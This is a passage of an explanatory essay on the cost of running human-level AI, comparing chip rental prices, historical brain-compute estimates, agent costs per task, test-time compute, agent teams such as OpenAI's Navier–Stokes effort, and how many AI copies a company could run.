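The same chip can rent for very different prices. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), updated in October 2026, lists H100s from $1.49 an hour on the marketplace Vast.ai. Big cloud companies charge much more. Laurent's *Cloud GPU Rental Prices* (2026) lists a server with eight H100s at $55.04 an hour from Amazon and $88.49 from Google, or $6.88 and $11.06 per chip. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* gives median advertised prices for November 2026 of $1.60 an hour for chips released from 2020 to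 2023, including the H100, and $5.45 for newer ones. The examples below use these medians, although an H100 from Amazon costs about four times the $1.60 median.

### One chip, 500 chips and a shared model

If a mind needs 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s, Carlsmith's central estimate for a brain, one H100 supplies enough computing power at half its peak 8-bit speed. If the mind also fits in the chip's memory, running it costs $1.60 an hour, or about $14,000 for a year of continuous use. A mind that needs 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s, the top of Carlsmith's mechanistic range, would take 50 chips running at peak speed and cost $80 an hour.

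A mind that stores one byte for each of 10<sup>14</sup> synapses needs 100 terabytes of memory, which makes it far more expensive. Nvidia's B200, the generation before Rubin, has 192 gigabytes, so the mind would need 521 of them. At the median price of $5.45 an hour each, they cost about $2,800 an hour, or $25 million a year. gpu-cost.pages.dev's *NVIDIA B200 rental price per hour* found ordinary rates as low as $3.50 in June 2026, which would lower the total to about $1,800 an hour. If the machine also had to store the address of the neuron at the end of each synapse, the total at the median price would rise sixfold, to about $17,000 an hour.

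Buying the machine might be cheaper for an owner who kept it busy. IntuitionLabs found estimates of $3 million to $6.5 million for a rack of 72 GB300 chips, each with 288 gigabytes of memory. Five racks would hold the 100 terabytes and cost $15 million to $32.5 million. Over four years of continuous use, that is about $430 to $930 an hour, not including electricity, cooling or staff.

Language models are much cheaper per stream because many users share them. In the earlier example of DeepSeek-V3, 54 H100s served 247 users at once, each receiving 116 tokens a second:

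54 chips × $1.60 ÷ 247 streams = $0.35 per hour

Each user receives about 418,000 tokens in that hour, at 84 cents per million. The fastest arrangement for a single user took 14 chips and would cost $22.40 an hour, but it was less than twice as fast.

| Case | Chips | Price per chip-hour | Streams | Cost per stream-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mind needing 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s | 1 H100 | $1.60 | 1 | $1.60 |
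| Mind with a byte for every synapse | 521 B200s | $5.45 | 1 | $2,800 |
| DeepSeek-V3, one user | 14 H100s | $1.60 | 1 | $22.40 |
| DeepSeek-V3, shared | 54 H100s | $1.60 | 247 | $0.35 |

The 35-cent figure assumes that all 247 places are taken. If half of them are empty, the cost per user doubles, because the owner pays for the chips either way.

### Identical copies and separate minds

Batching requires every stream to use the same weights, so identical copies of a human-level AI could share chips even while working on different problems. A hundred copies of the mind with 100 terabytes of synapses would cost about $28 an hour each, if the machine were fast enough to run them all and had enough memory for their separate working records.

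Minds that change their own weights as they learn lose much of this advantage. After a year in different jobs, two copies would have different weights, so the machine would have to store and read both sets. One Vera Rubin rack can hold about 25 sets of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's weights at 800 gigabytes each.

The loss is smaller if learning changes only a few of the weights. If each mind's private changes took up 1 per cent as much memory as the original weights, the rack could hold one shared set of weights and nearly 2,500 sets of changes, ignoring the memory needed for working records. For a model that uses all its weights at every step, serving 100 such minds would require reading about twice as much data from memory as serving one, instead of 100 times as much. Minds could also store what they learn as written notes and leave the weights unchanged, as many AI agents now do to carry information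 from one task to the next.

This affects the price of the research community that Hall thought unlimited self-improvement would need. A thousand identical researchers are cheap to run together but likely to share the same blind spots, so researchers who have each learned different things would be more useful for correcting one another, though they would cost more.

### Price estimates since Moravec

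Moravec thought cost would delay human-level machines even after supercomputers became powerful enough. He argued that machines costing tens of millions of dollars would not be "wasted doing what any human can do" while they could be solving scientific problems that nothing else could. Human-level machines would make economic sense only when they cost less than people, "say when their 'brains' cost about $1,000". The five racks needed for a brain's synapses also cost tens of millions of dollars.

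Grace (2015), of AI Impacts, thought $1,000 was much too low a threshold. A $1,000 machine that worked 40 hours a week for three years would cost 16 cents an hour and could earn several hundred times that. She estimated that a computer that replaced a $50-an-hour worker around the clock for three years would be worth about $1 million. Hall's price for a brain-level machine in 2009, $25,000 to $250,000, was already well below that.

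In the Foresight Institute post where he gave this price, Hall was comfortable with the lower figure in the long run. He expected chip designers to adapt the hardware once people knew which algorithms AI needed, as they had done for graphics. He predicted that by 2020 the machine would cost a few hundred dollars, or at most a few thousand. His prediction was roughly right. The RTX 4090, which went on sale in 2022 for about $1,600, does 83 trillion operations per second, near the top of Hall's range of 10 to 100 trillion. The card costs about $19 per trillion operations per second, compared with $2,500 for the complete systems of 2009. IntuitionLabs puts the price of an H100 at $25,000 to $31,000 in August 2026, or $12 to $16 per trillion 8-bit operations per second.

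In April 2015, when one FLOP/s cost about 10<sup>-13</sup> dollars an hour, Grace calculated the hourly cost of matching the brain's computing power under several estimates. Moravec's estimate, which she converted to 3 × 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP/s, gave $3 an hour. Grace wrote that if this were right and hardware mattered much more than software, "we would already be in the robot revolution". Kurzweil's estimate of 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP/s gave $1,000 an hour. The three levels of emulation that Sandberg and Bostrom described would cost $100,000, $1 billion and $1 trillion an hour.

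An H100 rented for $1.60 an hour costs 8 × 10<sup>-16</sup> dollars an hour for each FLOP/s, a 125-fold fall in eleven and a half years. Grace had estimated that prices fell tenfold about every four years, which would have made computing about 800 times cheaper by now. Even the 125-fold fall overstates how much cheaper the hardware has become, because part of it comes from counting less precise operations.

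That July, AI Impacts' *Costs of human-level hardware* (2015) added a price based on communication. It multiplied the brain's estimated traversed edges per second by the hourly cost of each on a supercomputer, and got $4,700 to $170,000 an hour. Repeating the earlier count of memory reads with B200s instead of Rubin chips gives a rough figure for today. Each B200 reads 8 terabytes a second, so the job takes between 72 and 2,560 of them.

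| What the price covers | Cost per hour, 2015 | Cost per hour, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 3 × 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP/s | $3 | 2.4 cents |
| Kurzweil, 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP/s | $1,000 | $8 |
| Emulation with spiking neurons, 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s | $100,000 | $800 |
| Emulation of electrophysiology, 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP/s | $1 billion | $8 million |
| Brain's traffic in traversed edges | $4,700 to $170,000 | $400 to $14,000 |

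The price of communication has therefore fallen only about twelvefold, and perhaps less, since the new figure leaves out the network between chips. The same chips supply both arithmetic and communication, so a buyer would pay only the larger of the two costs. For a brain-like program, that is now clearly communication.

Slow storage is cheap. AI Impacts estimated that a brain stores 10 to 100 terabytes, and calculated that disks holding that much would cost less than 7 cents an hour. Keeping 100 terabytes in fast accelerator memory costs about 40,000 times as much.

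Grace also estimated when each kind of mind would become competitive with a person who costs $100 an hour. Her estimate for spiking neurons was 2027. The arithmetic needed to simulate them still costs $800 an hour, eight times as much as the person.

### What OpenAI's researchers spend

For AI that already does skilled work, actual bills are a better guide to cost than estimates of the brain's computing power. In October 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, which outside customers pay. That would be $600,000 over a year of 250 working days.

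The investor Tunguz, using OpenAI's earlier data, put the figure at $14 a day in late March. By mid-August it had risen to more than $600, as Fortune (2026) also reported. Researchers in the top tenth were then spending over $7,000 a day, and by November Udinmwen reported a top figure of $23,000.

Tunguz also notes that OpenAI's research staff logged 3.14 agent-workdays for every eight-hour human shift in August. If an agent-workday is eight hours of running time, that is about 25 agent-hours per shift, so $600 works out to about $24 per agent-hour. The true average is probably higher, because $600 is the median and heavy users raise the mean.

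Even $24 is about 70 times the 35 cents an hour that a stream of DeepSeek-V3 costs. A gap is expected because OpenAI's researchers use larger models, agents read long files as well as write text, and list prices cover salaries, training and profit. OpenAI's own cost for the same work is lower than the list price, unless it has to turn customers away to serve its researchers.

These bills also don't measure the cost of replacing a researcher, because OpenAI still pays someone to choose the agents' problems and check their results.

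### AI and human costs for equal work

Cost per finished task is a fairer comparison than cost per hour, because an AI may do more or less work in an hour than a person does. OpenAI estimated that models were faster than experts and roughly 100 times cheaper on the professional tasks in GDPval. Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025) reported that in blind tests on 220 of the tasks, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the experts 47.6 per cent of the time.

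The comparison changes once people check the work, which is why *GDPval* (2025) also analyses models working under human oversight. Suppose the model costs a hundredth as much as an expert, checking its work costs a quarter as much as doing the job, and the expert redoes everything that falls short:

0.01 + 0.25 + (0.524 × 1) = 0.78 of the expert's cost

The hundredfold saving shrinks to 22 per cent, which leaves the cost at 78 per cent of the expert's. Making the model free would hardly change this, but raising its success rate to 90 per cent would cut the cost to 36 per cent of the expert's. For work that needs checking, reliability therefore affects the total cost much more than the price of computing does.

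In December 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord asked in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* whether agents become more expensive as their tasks get longer. METR measures an agent's *time horizon*, the length of task it completes half the time, based on how long the task takes people. Ord divided the cost of reaching a given horizon by its length to get an hourly rate. If an agent costs $20 to run on a task that takes a person two hours, its rate is $10 an hour, however quickly it finishes.

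Ord took the numbers from a METR chart that shows how each agent's horizon grows with its budget. Human engineers cost at least $120 an hour, and their cost rises in proportion to the length of the task. The agents' lowest hourly rates ranged from 40 cents for Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 to $40 for OpenAI's o3, but these rates rose sharply near the limit of each agent's ability. Grok 4 rose to $13 an hour. GPT-5 cost $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 on two-hour tasks, while o3 reached $350 at its full horizon of an hour and a half. An agent fails half the time at its full horizon, so each success there costs about twice as much.

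Ord found that agents with longer horizons tended to cost more per hour, and called this moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially. If so, the first AI able to do a month-long project might cost more than the person it replaced, and companies would have to wait for prices to fall. He acknowledged that he had few models to compare and that METR had estimated the OpenAI prices from those of an older, more expensive model.

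Ord's method also overstates costs. For a two-hour horizon, he divides the budget in METR's chart by two hours, but that budget is a limit that applies to every task, and most two-hour tasks used only part of it. The limit has to be large enough for much longer tasks, because an agent must complete some of those to reach a two-hour horizon.

METR's public data also record the tokens used on each task. When a model completed a task near its horizon, the tokens cost about 3 per cent of what a person would, with no upward trend from one model to the next. GPT-5's median cost for one- to two-hour tasks was $1.29. Unlike Ord's chart, this approach probably understates costs, because agents tend to succeed on the tasks that are cheap for them. It is still better evidence than the chart about whether costs are rising, since it covers more models and uses the measured tokens for each task.

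Both calculations concern tasks with a clear end. In research there is usually more to find, and agents run out of ideas sooner than people do. METR (2026) measured this with an *expenditure horizon*, the budget at which people become better value than an AI. It used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Two leading contributors suggested that cutting the training time by 1 per cent takes about 16 hours of work, which METR priced at roughly $2,500.

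METR then gave agents the contest's record program from March 2026, which trained the model in about 86 seconds. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements to it, but GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 did not. The agents' expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,000. At the human rate, $3,000 buys an improvement of only about 1.2 per cent.

An agent that beats a person on a $1,000 budget wouldn't necessarily win on $2,000 by running twice. METR compares this to picking apples. An agent quickly picks the ones within its reach, so a second run finds few left, while people are slower but can reach higher. The result comes from a single problem, and METR notes that the developers may have trained their models on it.

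Experiments accounted for 70 to 90 per cent of the cost of most runs, because each agent had constant use of four H100 servers. Better management would reduce that, but an AI researcher would still need a budget for experiments as well as for running the AI itself.

### Falling prices and rising bills

The price of a given level of AI ability falls much faster than the price of chips. In March 2025 Epoch AI tracked the cheapest model that reached a given score on each of several benchmarks. The price per token fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score, with a median of 50-fold. The price of matching GPT-4's score on a set of difficult science questions fell 40-fold a year. The steepest falls were the most recent, so they may not last. Developers can also train small models to do well on a known benchmark, which makes the models look more capable than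 they are.

If costs fell 40-fold a year, work that costs $120 an hour would cost $3 an hour after one year and less than 8 cents after two. Hall had expected the first human-level AI to become a thousand times cheaper to run over ten years. At this rate, that drop would take less than two years.

Chip rents, by contrast, have risen. Sarı's median for the newest chips rose from $2.12 an hour in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026, although the mix of chips on offer changed. The median for the H100's generation also rose, from $1.35 to $1.60, even though those chips were two years older. Cheaper ability therefore comes from newer chips that do more work per hour and, above all, from better algorithms and smaller models.

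Total spending rises because people move to stronger models, give them longer tasks and run several at once. Ord estimates that over seven years the largest models grew 4,000-fold and the number of tokens used per task grew about 100,000-fold. A company may also find a thousand more tasks worth paying for when the price of a task falls from $50 to $1.

In *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, Emberson values OpenAI researchers' use at the prices customers pay, which gives a median of $2,400 a day. If that median kept doubling every month for another year, it would reach nearly $10 million a day, so the growth must slow down soon.

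The first human-level AI could be expensive to run, even if a system with the same abilities becomes cheap a year later. Its developer would probably use however much computing power it needed to work, then reduce the cost.

### Electricity

At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, an ordinary price for a large customer, the brain's 20 watts would cost 0.2 cents an hour.

Colossus 2 uses 430 watts for each 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s, which would cost 4 cents an hour, not counting cooling. A server with eight H100s draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so the shared copy of DeepSeek-V3 uses roughly 280 watts per user. That is 14 times as much as a brain uses, but it costs only 3 cents an hour, less than a tenth of the rent.

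The machine with a byte for every synapse uses far more power. Its five GB300 racks would draw about 140 kilowatts each, or 700 kilowatts in total, as much as 35,000 brains. The electricity would cost $70 an hour. Power would have been a serious obstacle in 2007. BlueGene/L drew 1.4 megawatts, so running a single human-level mind on the whole machine would have cost $140 an hour in electricity at the same price per kilowatt-hour, more than the $120 an hour for a software engineer in METR's chart.

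### Paying users and wages

Moravec's objection was about opportunity cost, the value of the best other use for the same machine. Scientists used supercomputers to simulate weather and physics, and companies now use chips to serve customers. The 521 B200s that hold one brain's synapses could serve at least 2,200 users of DeepSeek-V3 at once, even if each B200 did no more work than an H100. Running the brain-like mind would have to be worth more to the chips' owner than serving all those users.

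Rent normally includes this cost, because an owner won't accept less for a chip than other customers would pay. But in a shortage, renters may not find chips even at a high price. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* compared looking for chips in early 2026 to booking seats on "the last flight out", with high prices and almost nothing available. New models can also change what a chip is worth within months. According to Tunguz, the B200's premium over the older H200 shrank to 28 cents an hour by November 2025, then grew to $1.80 after OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026.

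In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the economist Pascual Restrepo models an economy in which computers can do all valuable work. As computing power grows, wages in the model approach the opportunity cost of the computing needed to reproduce a person's work. Employers wouldn't pay much more than that because a machine could do the job instead, and workers wouldn't have to accept much less because hiring them frees computing for other uses.

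The hourly cost of a human-level AI would then set the price of human labour. If one H100 could do everything a worker does, wages would head towards $1.60 an hour at today's rents. If the job took 521 B200s, the limit would be $2,800 an hour, and nearly everyone would be cheaper than the machine. But if human-level AI made each chip far more productive, companies would bid up rents, and the wage limit would rise with them. Restrepo still finds that labour's share of total income falls towards zero, because the supply of computing keeps growing while the number of workers does not.

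## What a whole cluster adds to one AI

A developer whose trained model runs well on a few accelerators might one day have 10,000 times as many. The extra chips could let the model write faster, reason for longer, try the same problem many times, or run as a large group of agents that work together.

As a developer adds chips, speed is the first thing to stop improving. The 100-gigabyte model in the earlier example wrote fastest on twelve chips, and adding more slowed it down because the chips spent longer exchanging results. Specialised chips raise that limit, but a single stream of text still uses only a small part of a large cluster. To use the rest, the developer has to divide the work among several streams.

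### Amdahl's law

Some steps of a job have to wait for earlier ones, and the computer engineer Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967 that these steps limit how much extra processors can help. If a share s of the job is sequential and n processors split the rest perfectly, then:

speedup = 1 ÷ (s + (1 − s) ÷ n)

If a job takes 100 hours on one processor and 5 of those hours are sequential, 10,000 processors can cut the other 95 hours to 34 seconds, but the 5 hours remain. The job can never run more than 20 times as fast, however many processors it uses, and the first 100 already make it almost 17 times as fast.

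| Sequential share | Speedup on 10 processors | On 100 | On 10,000 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20.0 | 20 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 99 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 9.9 | 91 | 909 | 1,000 |

Nobody knows how much of scientific research has to be done in sequence, but the share is probably well above zero, since the result of one experiment often determines which one to do next. The law also assumes a job of fixed size, but a laboratory with a bigger cluster could take on a bigger job. It could test 10,000 candidate materials in the time it used to spend on 100, with all its chips in use. Extra hardware therefore tends to increase the amount of work done more than it shortens any one piece of work.

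### Longer reasoning

Longer reasoning takes more time but doesn't require more chips. If a line of reasoning takes a minute, one 10,000 times as long would take about a week at the same speed.

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute measured how much models benefit from longer runs. They gave six models from 2025 and early 2026 much larger token budgets than usual. When a run grew too long for a model to handle at once, the model summarised the earlier part and carried on. It could also submit up to 999 answers.

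Raising the token budget from 1 million to 10 million increased the average score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by 11.7 percentage points. The test used only twelve problems, and the gain varied greatly between models. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many subjects, raising the budget from 64,000 to 5 million tokens added 11.9 points. On SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering test, almost doubling a budget of 16 million tokens added only 0.3 points.

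The models usually stopped producing new ideas before they used up their tokens. Without feedback on their answers, they ended 94 per cent of FrontierMath runs by repeatedly submitting essentially the same answer, so a larger budget would have made no difference to those runs. Newer models made better use of extra tokens, and most of them were still improving on FrontierMath at the largest budget, while the two oldest had levelled off.

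A token budget that is too small can hide an agent's ability. In *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026), an agent limited to 115,000 output tokens completed only 1 of 48 attempts at building a simulation, because it used up its tokens before writing anything. With twice the limit, it completed 32 of 62, and the energy per success fell at least eightfold.

Too much reasoning can reduce performance. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that a web-browsing agent succeeded 24.3 per cent of the time with 256 tokens of thinking and 32.5 per cent with 8,192, but only about 26 per cent with 16,384.

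### Many independent attempts

Independent attempts suit a cluster well because the chips running them don't need to communicate. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>

If each attempt has a 0.1 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63 per cent with 1,000 attempts and almost 100 per cent with 10,000. If each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance, 10,000 attempts raise the overall chance to only 1 per cent, and if each has no chance, more attempts don't help.

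Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, tried this with models of the time. On a set of real software faults, one DeepSeek model fixed 15.9 per cent at the first attempt. With 250 attempts at each, it fixed 56 per cent at least once, which beat the best single-attempt system of the day. The chance of a fix must have been close to zero for many of the faults, because 250 attempts would have fixed virtually all of them if each attempt had had a 15.9 per cent chance of success. On a set of competition programming problems, the older Pythia models solved none, even with 10,000 attempts at each.

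The formula gives the chance that at least one attempt is right, but someone still has to find the right answer. A computer can test a program automatically, but mathematics questions with a plain numerical answer have no such test. On these, Brown and colleagues found that a small Llama model produced at least one right answer to 82.9 per cent of problems in 100 attempts and to 98.4 per cent in 10,000. When they used majority vote or models trained to score answers to choose among the attempts, the share of problems they got right rose from 40.5 to at most 41.4 per cent over the same range, so a hundred times as much computing gained less than one percentage point. Voting can't help when a model gives the same wrong answer more often than the right one.

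Newer models have the same difficulty. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, had five low-cost models each write three programs per problem for 100 problems. When they chose the program that passed the most examples printed with the problem, 453 of the 500 submissions were correct. When each model judged its own programs, only 376 were correct, 8.6 percentage points worse than making a single attempt. Much of the loss came from models failing to name a usable program. Submitting the first program in those cases turned the loss into a gain of 3.6 points over a single attempt.

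Repeated attempts also work only on tasks the agent can restart. An agent that has sent an email or deleted a file can't discard that attempt, so for office tasks Yang and colleagues had the models compare several plans and carry out only one.

Even with a perfect way of choosing the right answer, many short attempts don't always beat a long one. McFadyen and colleagues split the tokens of one long run between ten short ones and counted a success if any of the ten was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, this raised the score from 41.7 to 60.6 per cent. On FrontierMath it rose only from 62.5 to 65.3 per cent, and three of the newer models did worse with ten short runs than with one long one.

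### Teams of agents

Agents that communicate can divide a job, share discoveries and catch one another's mistakes, but they spend some of their effort on messages. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with teams of up to four on six kinds of task. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and gave the single agents extra rounds of reasoning to match the teams' total.

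The agents worked in four kinds of team. In the simplest, they worked separately and the system joined their answers without checking them. In the second, they debated as equals. In the third, a lead agent divided the work and reviewed the results. The fourth combined a leader with some direct discussion between agents. The table shows how the best and worst kinds of team scored compared with a single agent.

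| Task | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +81% | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | +6% | −11% |
| Work at a computer's command line | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | −2% | −15% |
| Crafting objects in *Minecraft* | −39% | −70% |

On average, the teams did 0.3 per cent worse than one agent. They did well at financial analysis because it divides easily into parts. One agent could study regulation and news while another read company filings and a third looked at operations. The teams did worse than a single agent at crafting objects in *Minecraft*, which takes a short sequence of steps. A single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials into place and made the object. A team gave the recipe to one agent, an unnecessary check of the materials to another and the crafting to a third. Amdahl's law predicts little gain from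 dividing such a task, and the extra work of coordination outweighed any gain.

Teams also tended to do worse than a single agent on tasks where the single agent already succeeded more than about 45 per cent of the time, since there was less room to improve and coordination still added overhead.

These results understate what a cluster could add. Kim and colleagues split a fixed budget among the agents in a team, so each could do less reasoning, whereas a developer with 10,000 times as many chips could give every agent a full budget. Four agents is also a very small team, and the models are now more than a year old.

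### The Navier–Stokes proof

The most impressive result from a large team is OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. Since the 1930s, mathematicians had wanted to know whether a smooth flow in three dimensions could develop a *singularity*, a point where the speed grows without limit in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million.

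OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company's agents proved that a fluid starting at rest can form a singularity if a smooth force acts on it. On 1 September, after hearing rumours that someone had solved two Millennium problems, OpenAI set a new internal model to work on all the open ones. It divided the agents into groups whose members could exchange messages, run code and read a stored copy of the internet. Some groups tried to prove that the flow always stays smooth, and others that it can break down.

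OpenAI also gave the agents some easier problems, including one about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction. Nearly 100 agents solved it in about 50 hours by showing that a singularity can form without any outside force. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and showed them the Euler solution. Occasionally it used Codex, its coding agent, to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them to the others. It also replaced the model with a further-trained version during the work.

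A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof on 5 September, 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours translating it into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The work on Navier–Stokes took 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion output tokens.

If all 10,000 agents had worked for the whole 88 hours, they would have run for about 100 years in total and averaged 41 tokens a second each. A single stream at 750 tokens a second, the top speed of OpenAI's fast service, would take five and a half years to write as much. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices. At the same rate, the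 Navier–Stokes share would cost $6.5 million, or about $7 per agent-hour.

This doesn't show how much of the success came from the number of agents. OpenAI did not report giving one agent, or 100, the same problem and the same number of tokens. The model was also new and much stronger than GPT-6 Astra. The Euler proof suggests that a far smaller team of such agents can already solve a famous problem.

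The agents also started from important human work. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces the strategy to two mathematicians in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. They built flows from an infinite series of well-behaved layers that together produce a singularity. Their construction needed a force that was not smooth, which the prize problem doesn't allow, so the remaining step was to make it work with a smooth one.

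Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been following the same route with the help of language models. They started about a year earlier and made slow progress until mid-August, when they proved that the Euler equations can break down under an outside force, as Scientific American reported. The rumours that prompted OpenAI's effort were about their work. OpenAI says its researchers and agents saw none of it before publication, but it can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. Buckmaster suggested in a statement that OpenAI may have benefited from that work.

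### Why mathematics suited a large team

A proof attempt requires only computing, and a failed one does no damage. The agents didn't have to wait for a laboratory or a customer, so they could spend all 88 hours reasoning. They could also send a partial result to thousands of others as text without losing any of it.

Mathematics also has an unusually reliable way to recognise a right answer. The mathematician Terence Tao, quoted in The Decoder's *Terence Tao argues AI could bring division of labor to math*, said that the amount of automation people can benefit from is "roughly proportionate to how stringent your verification is". In Live Science's *Proof by intimidation*, Tao said that making AI write its proofs in a formally verified language would mostly solve the problem of convincing but wrong proofs. Quanta Magazine notes that people still have to confirm that the computer checked the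 statement they wanted to prove.

The full Lean check came after the agents had found their proof. During the search they had to choose which unfinished ideas to pursue, and OpenAI doesn't say how much formal checking helped with that. Their success suggests that strong models can judge partial mathematical arguments fairly well. It is less clear that they could do the same in a field such as economic policy, where a wrong idea can go unnoticed for years.

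### How many copies a company could run

Hall believed that a top supercomputer devoted entirely to an AI would provide the equivalent of about one ordinary human. The Navier–Stokes team alone had 10,000 members, and published estimates for whole companies are much higher.

Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimates that OpenAI's hardware in 2025 could run about 7 million digital workers, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. The calculation starts from about 19 trillion tokens a day for GPT-5 and converts them into workers in two ways:

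- People think at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. Dividing 19 trillion by that gives 80 million workers.
- GPT-5 typically needed 100,000 to 1 million tokens for software tasks that take a person an hour, which is 800,000 to 8 million for a working day. This gives 2.4 million to 24 million workers.

The second method is better because it doesn't assume that a token from GPT-5 is worth as much as a token of human thought. Both methods count workers only for tasks that the AI can already do, so neither estimate means that OpenAI could have replaced 7 million employees.

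Epoch AI also divided OpenAI's computing power by Carlsmith's central estimate for a brain, 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s, and got about 100,000 workers. This is one seventieth of its main estimate of 7 million, because GPT-5 needs much less computation for these tasks than a brain is thought to use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI's computing power had since grown to the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s by the end of 2025, about one and a half times the total used for the main estimate.

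A company that trains its own model will usually have enough hardware to run many copies of it. The largest known training run took about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. If it lasted three months, the same chips could do the arithmetic for about 60,000 minds at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s each, though limited memory might reduce that number. Hall's estimate of one mind per machine left out the computing needed to create the mind.

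The owner of a cluster can run fewer copies of an AI to make each one faster. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, considered a model with 10 trillion parameters running on 1,000 chips of a kind he expected in 2027, with as much computing power as 100,000 H100s, or about a tenth of Colossus 2's. He estimated that these chips could run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second each, or 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second each. The second option makes each copy 30 times as fast but cuts total output about fifteenfold. Dean assumed no delays between chips, which makes the higher speed optimistic. For a leading AI company in early 2027, he forecast 300,000 copies at 230 tokens a second each, using only 6 per cent of the company's computing power.

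Demand may matter more than hardware in the longer run. Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, expects there could be hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and thinks computing power is unlikely to be the main limit. The number includes virtual friends and game characters, because Shiller defines a digital mind by traits such as stable goals and a consistent personality. Many of them could not do a person's job.

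Hall's premise could still hold for the first human-level AI if running one copy took nearly all of a cluster, but no current evidence from language models suggests that it would.

### A crowd of copies or one better mind

A thousand copies of a mediocre researcher may never have the idea that one excellent researcher would. Hall himself asked whether a sped-up AI with an IQ of 100 "would simply get a lot of work done" while one with an IQ of 140 or 200 would improve itself without limit.

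Tests of current models give some support to this worry. Yang and colleagues compared their low-cost models with a single attempt by the stronger Claude Opus 5.5. On office tasks, Opus succeeded 92.5 per cent of the time, while the best cheaper model reached only 51.2 per cent, even with extra computing. In mathematics, the best cheaper model scored 86.7 per cent against Opus's 95 per cent, but its extra attempts made it more expensive than Opus. In programming, however, one of the cheaper models beat Opus without extra computing.

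Robot control shows a similar pattern. *OpenRUA* (2026) found that making GPT-6 Astra reason harder raised its success rate from 62.5 to 69 per cent. Changing the model made a much bigger difference. Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded 24 per cent of the time at $93.30 per success, while Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded 75 per cent of the time at $11.20. None of these tests used close to 10,000 times the computing, but they suggest a better model usually helps more than a modest increase in hardware.

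Hall proposed a community of researchers as the way to overcome the limits of single minds, and he concluded that anyone who can build a machine with human-level intelligence can also build one that emulates the scientific community. He did not connect this conclusion to his hardware estimate. If one cluster can run thousands of copies, the first company with an AI at the level of a research scientist may also have the hardware to run such a community.

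Identical copies start with the same blind spots, but OpenAI's researchers made their groups differ. They gave the groups opposite versions of the problem, encouraged different approaches and decided when to share results. That was enough for one well-defined problem, but people chose the problem and managed the groups. A community that improved AI without human help would also have to choose its own questions and notice when all its members were making the same mistake.

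## Software, training and learning

A cluster with enough operations per second for thousands of minds still needs the right program. Hall's fourth premise was that no such program existed. His paper opens by quoting Alan Turing, who in 1950 could write about a thousand digits of program a day. Turing estimated that sixty people working at this pace for fifty years might write a thinking machine's program, provided they threw nothing away. The program would have been about a billion bits long. Turing preferred to write a simpler program that resembled a child's mind and then teach it.

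AI developers ended up much closer to Turing's second plan. People write the code that defines a language model's structure and training, but the model's abilities depend on its weights, which nobody writes by hand. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's weights take up 6.4 trillion bits, more than 6,000 times Turing's estimate. The weights are as much a part of the software as the code is, and producing them takes computation and data.

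### Training and running

Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token and running takes 2, but the larger difference is in the number of tokens. Meta's Llama 3 70B has 70 billion parameters and learned from 15 trillion tokens, so:

training: 6 × (7 × 10<sup>10</sup>) × (1.5 × 10<sup>13</sup>) = 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP

running: 2 × (7 × 10<sup>10</sup>) = 1.4 × 10<sup>11</sup> FLOP per token

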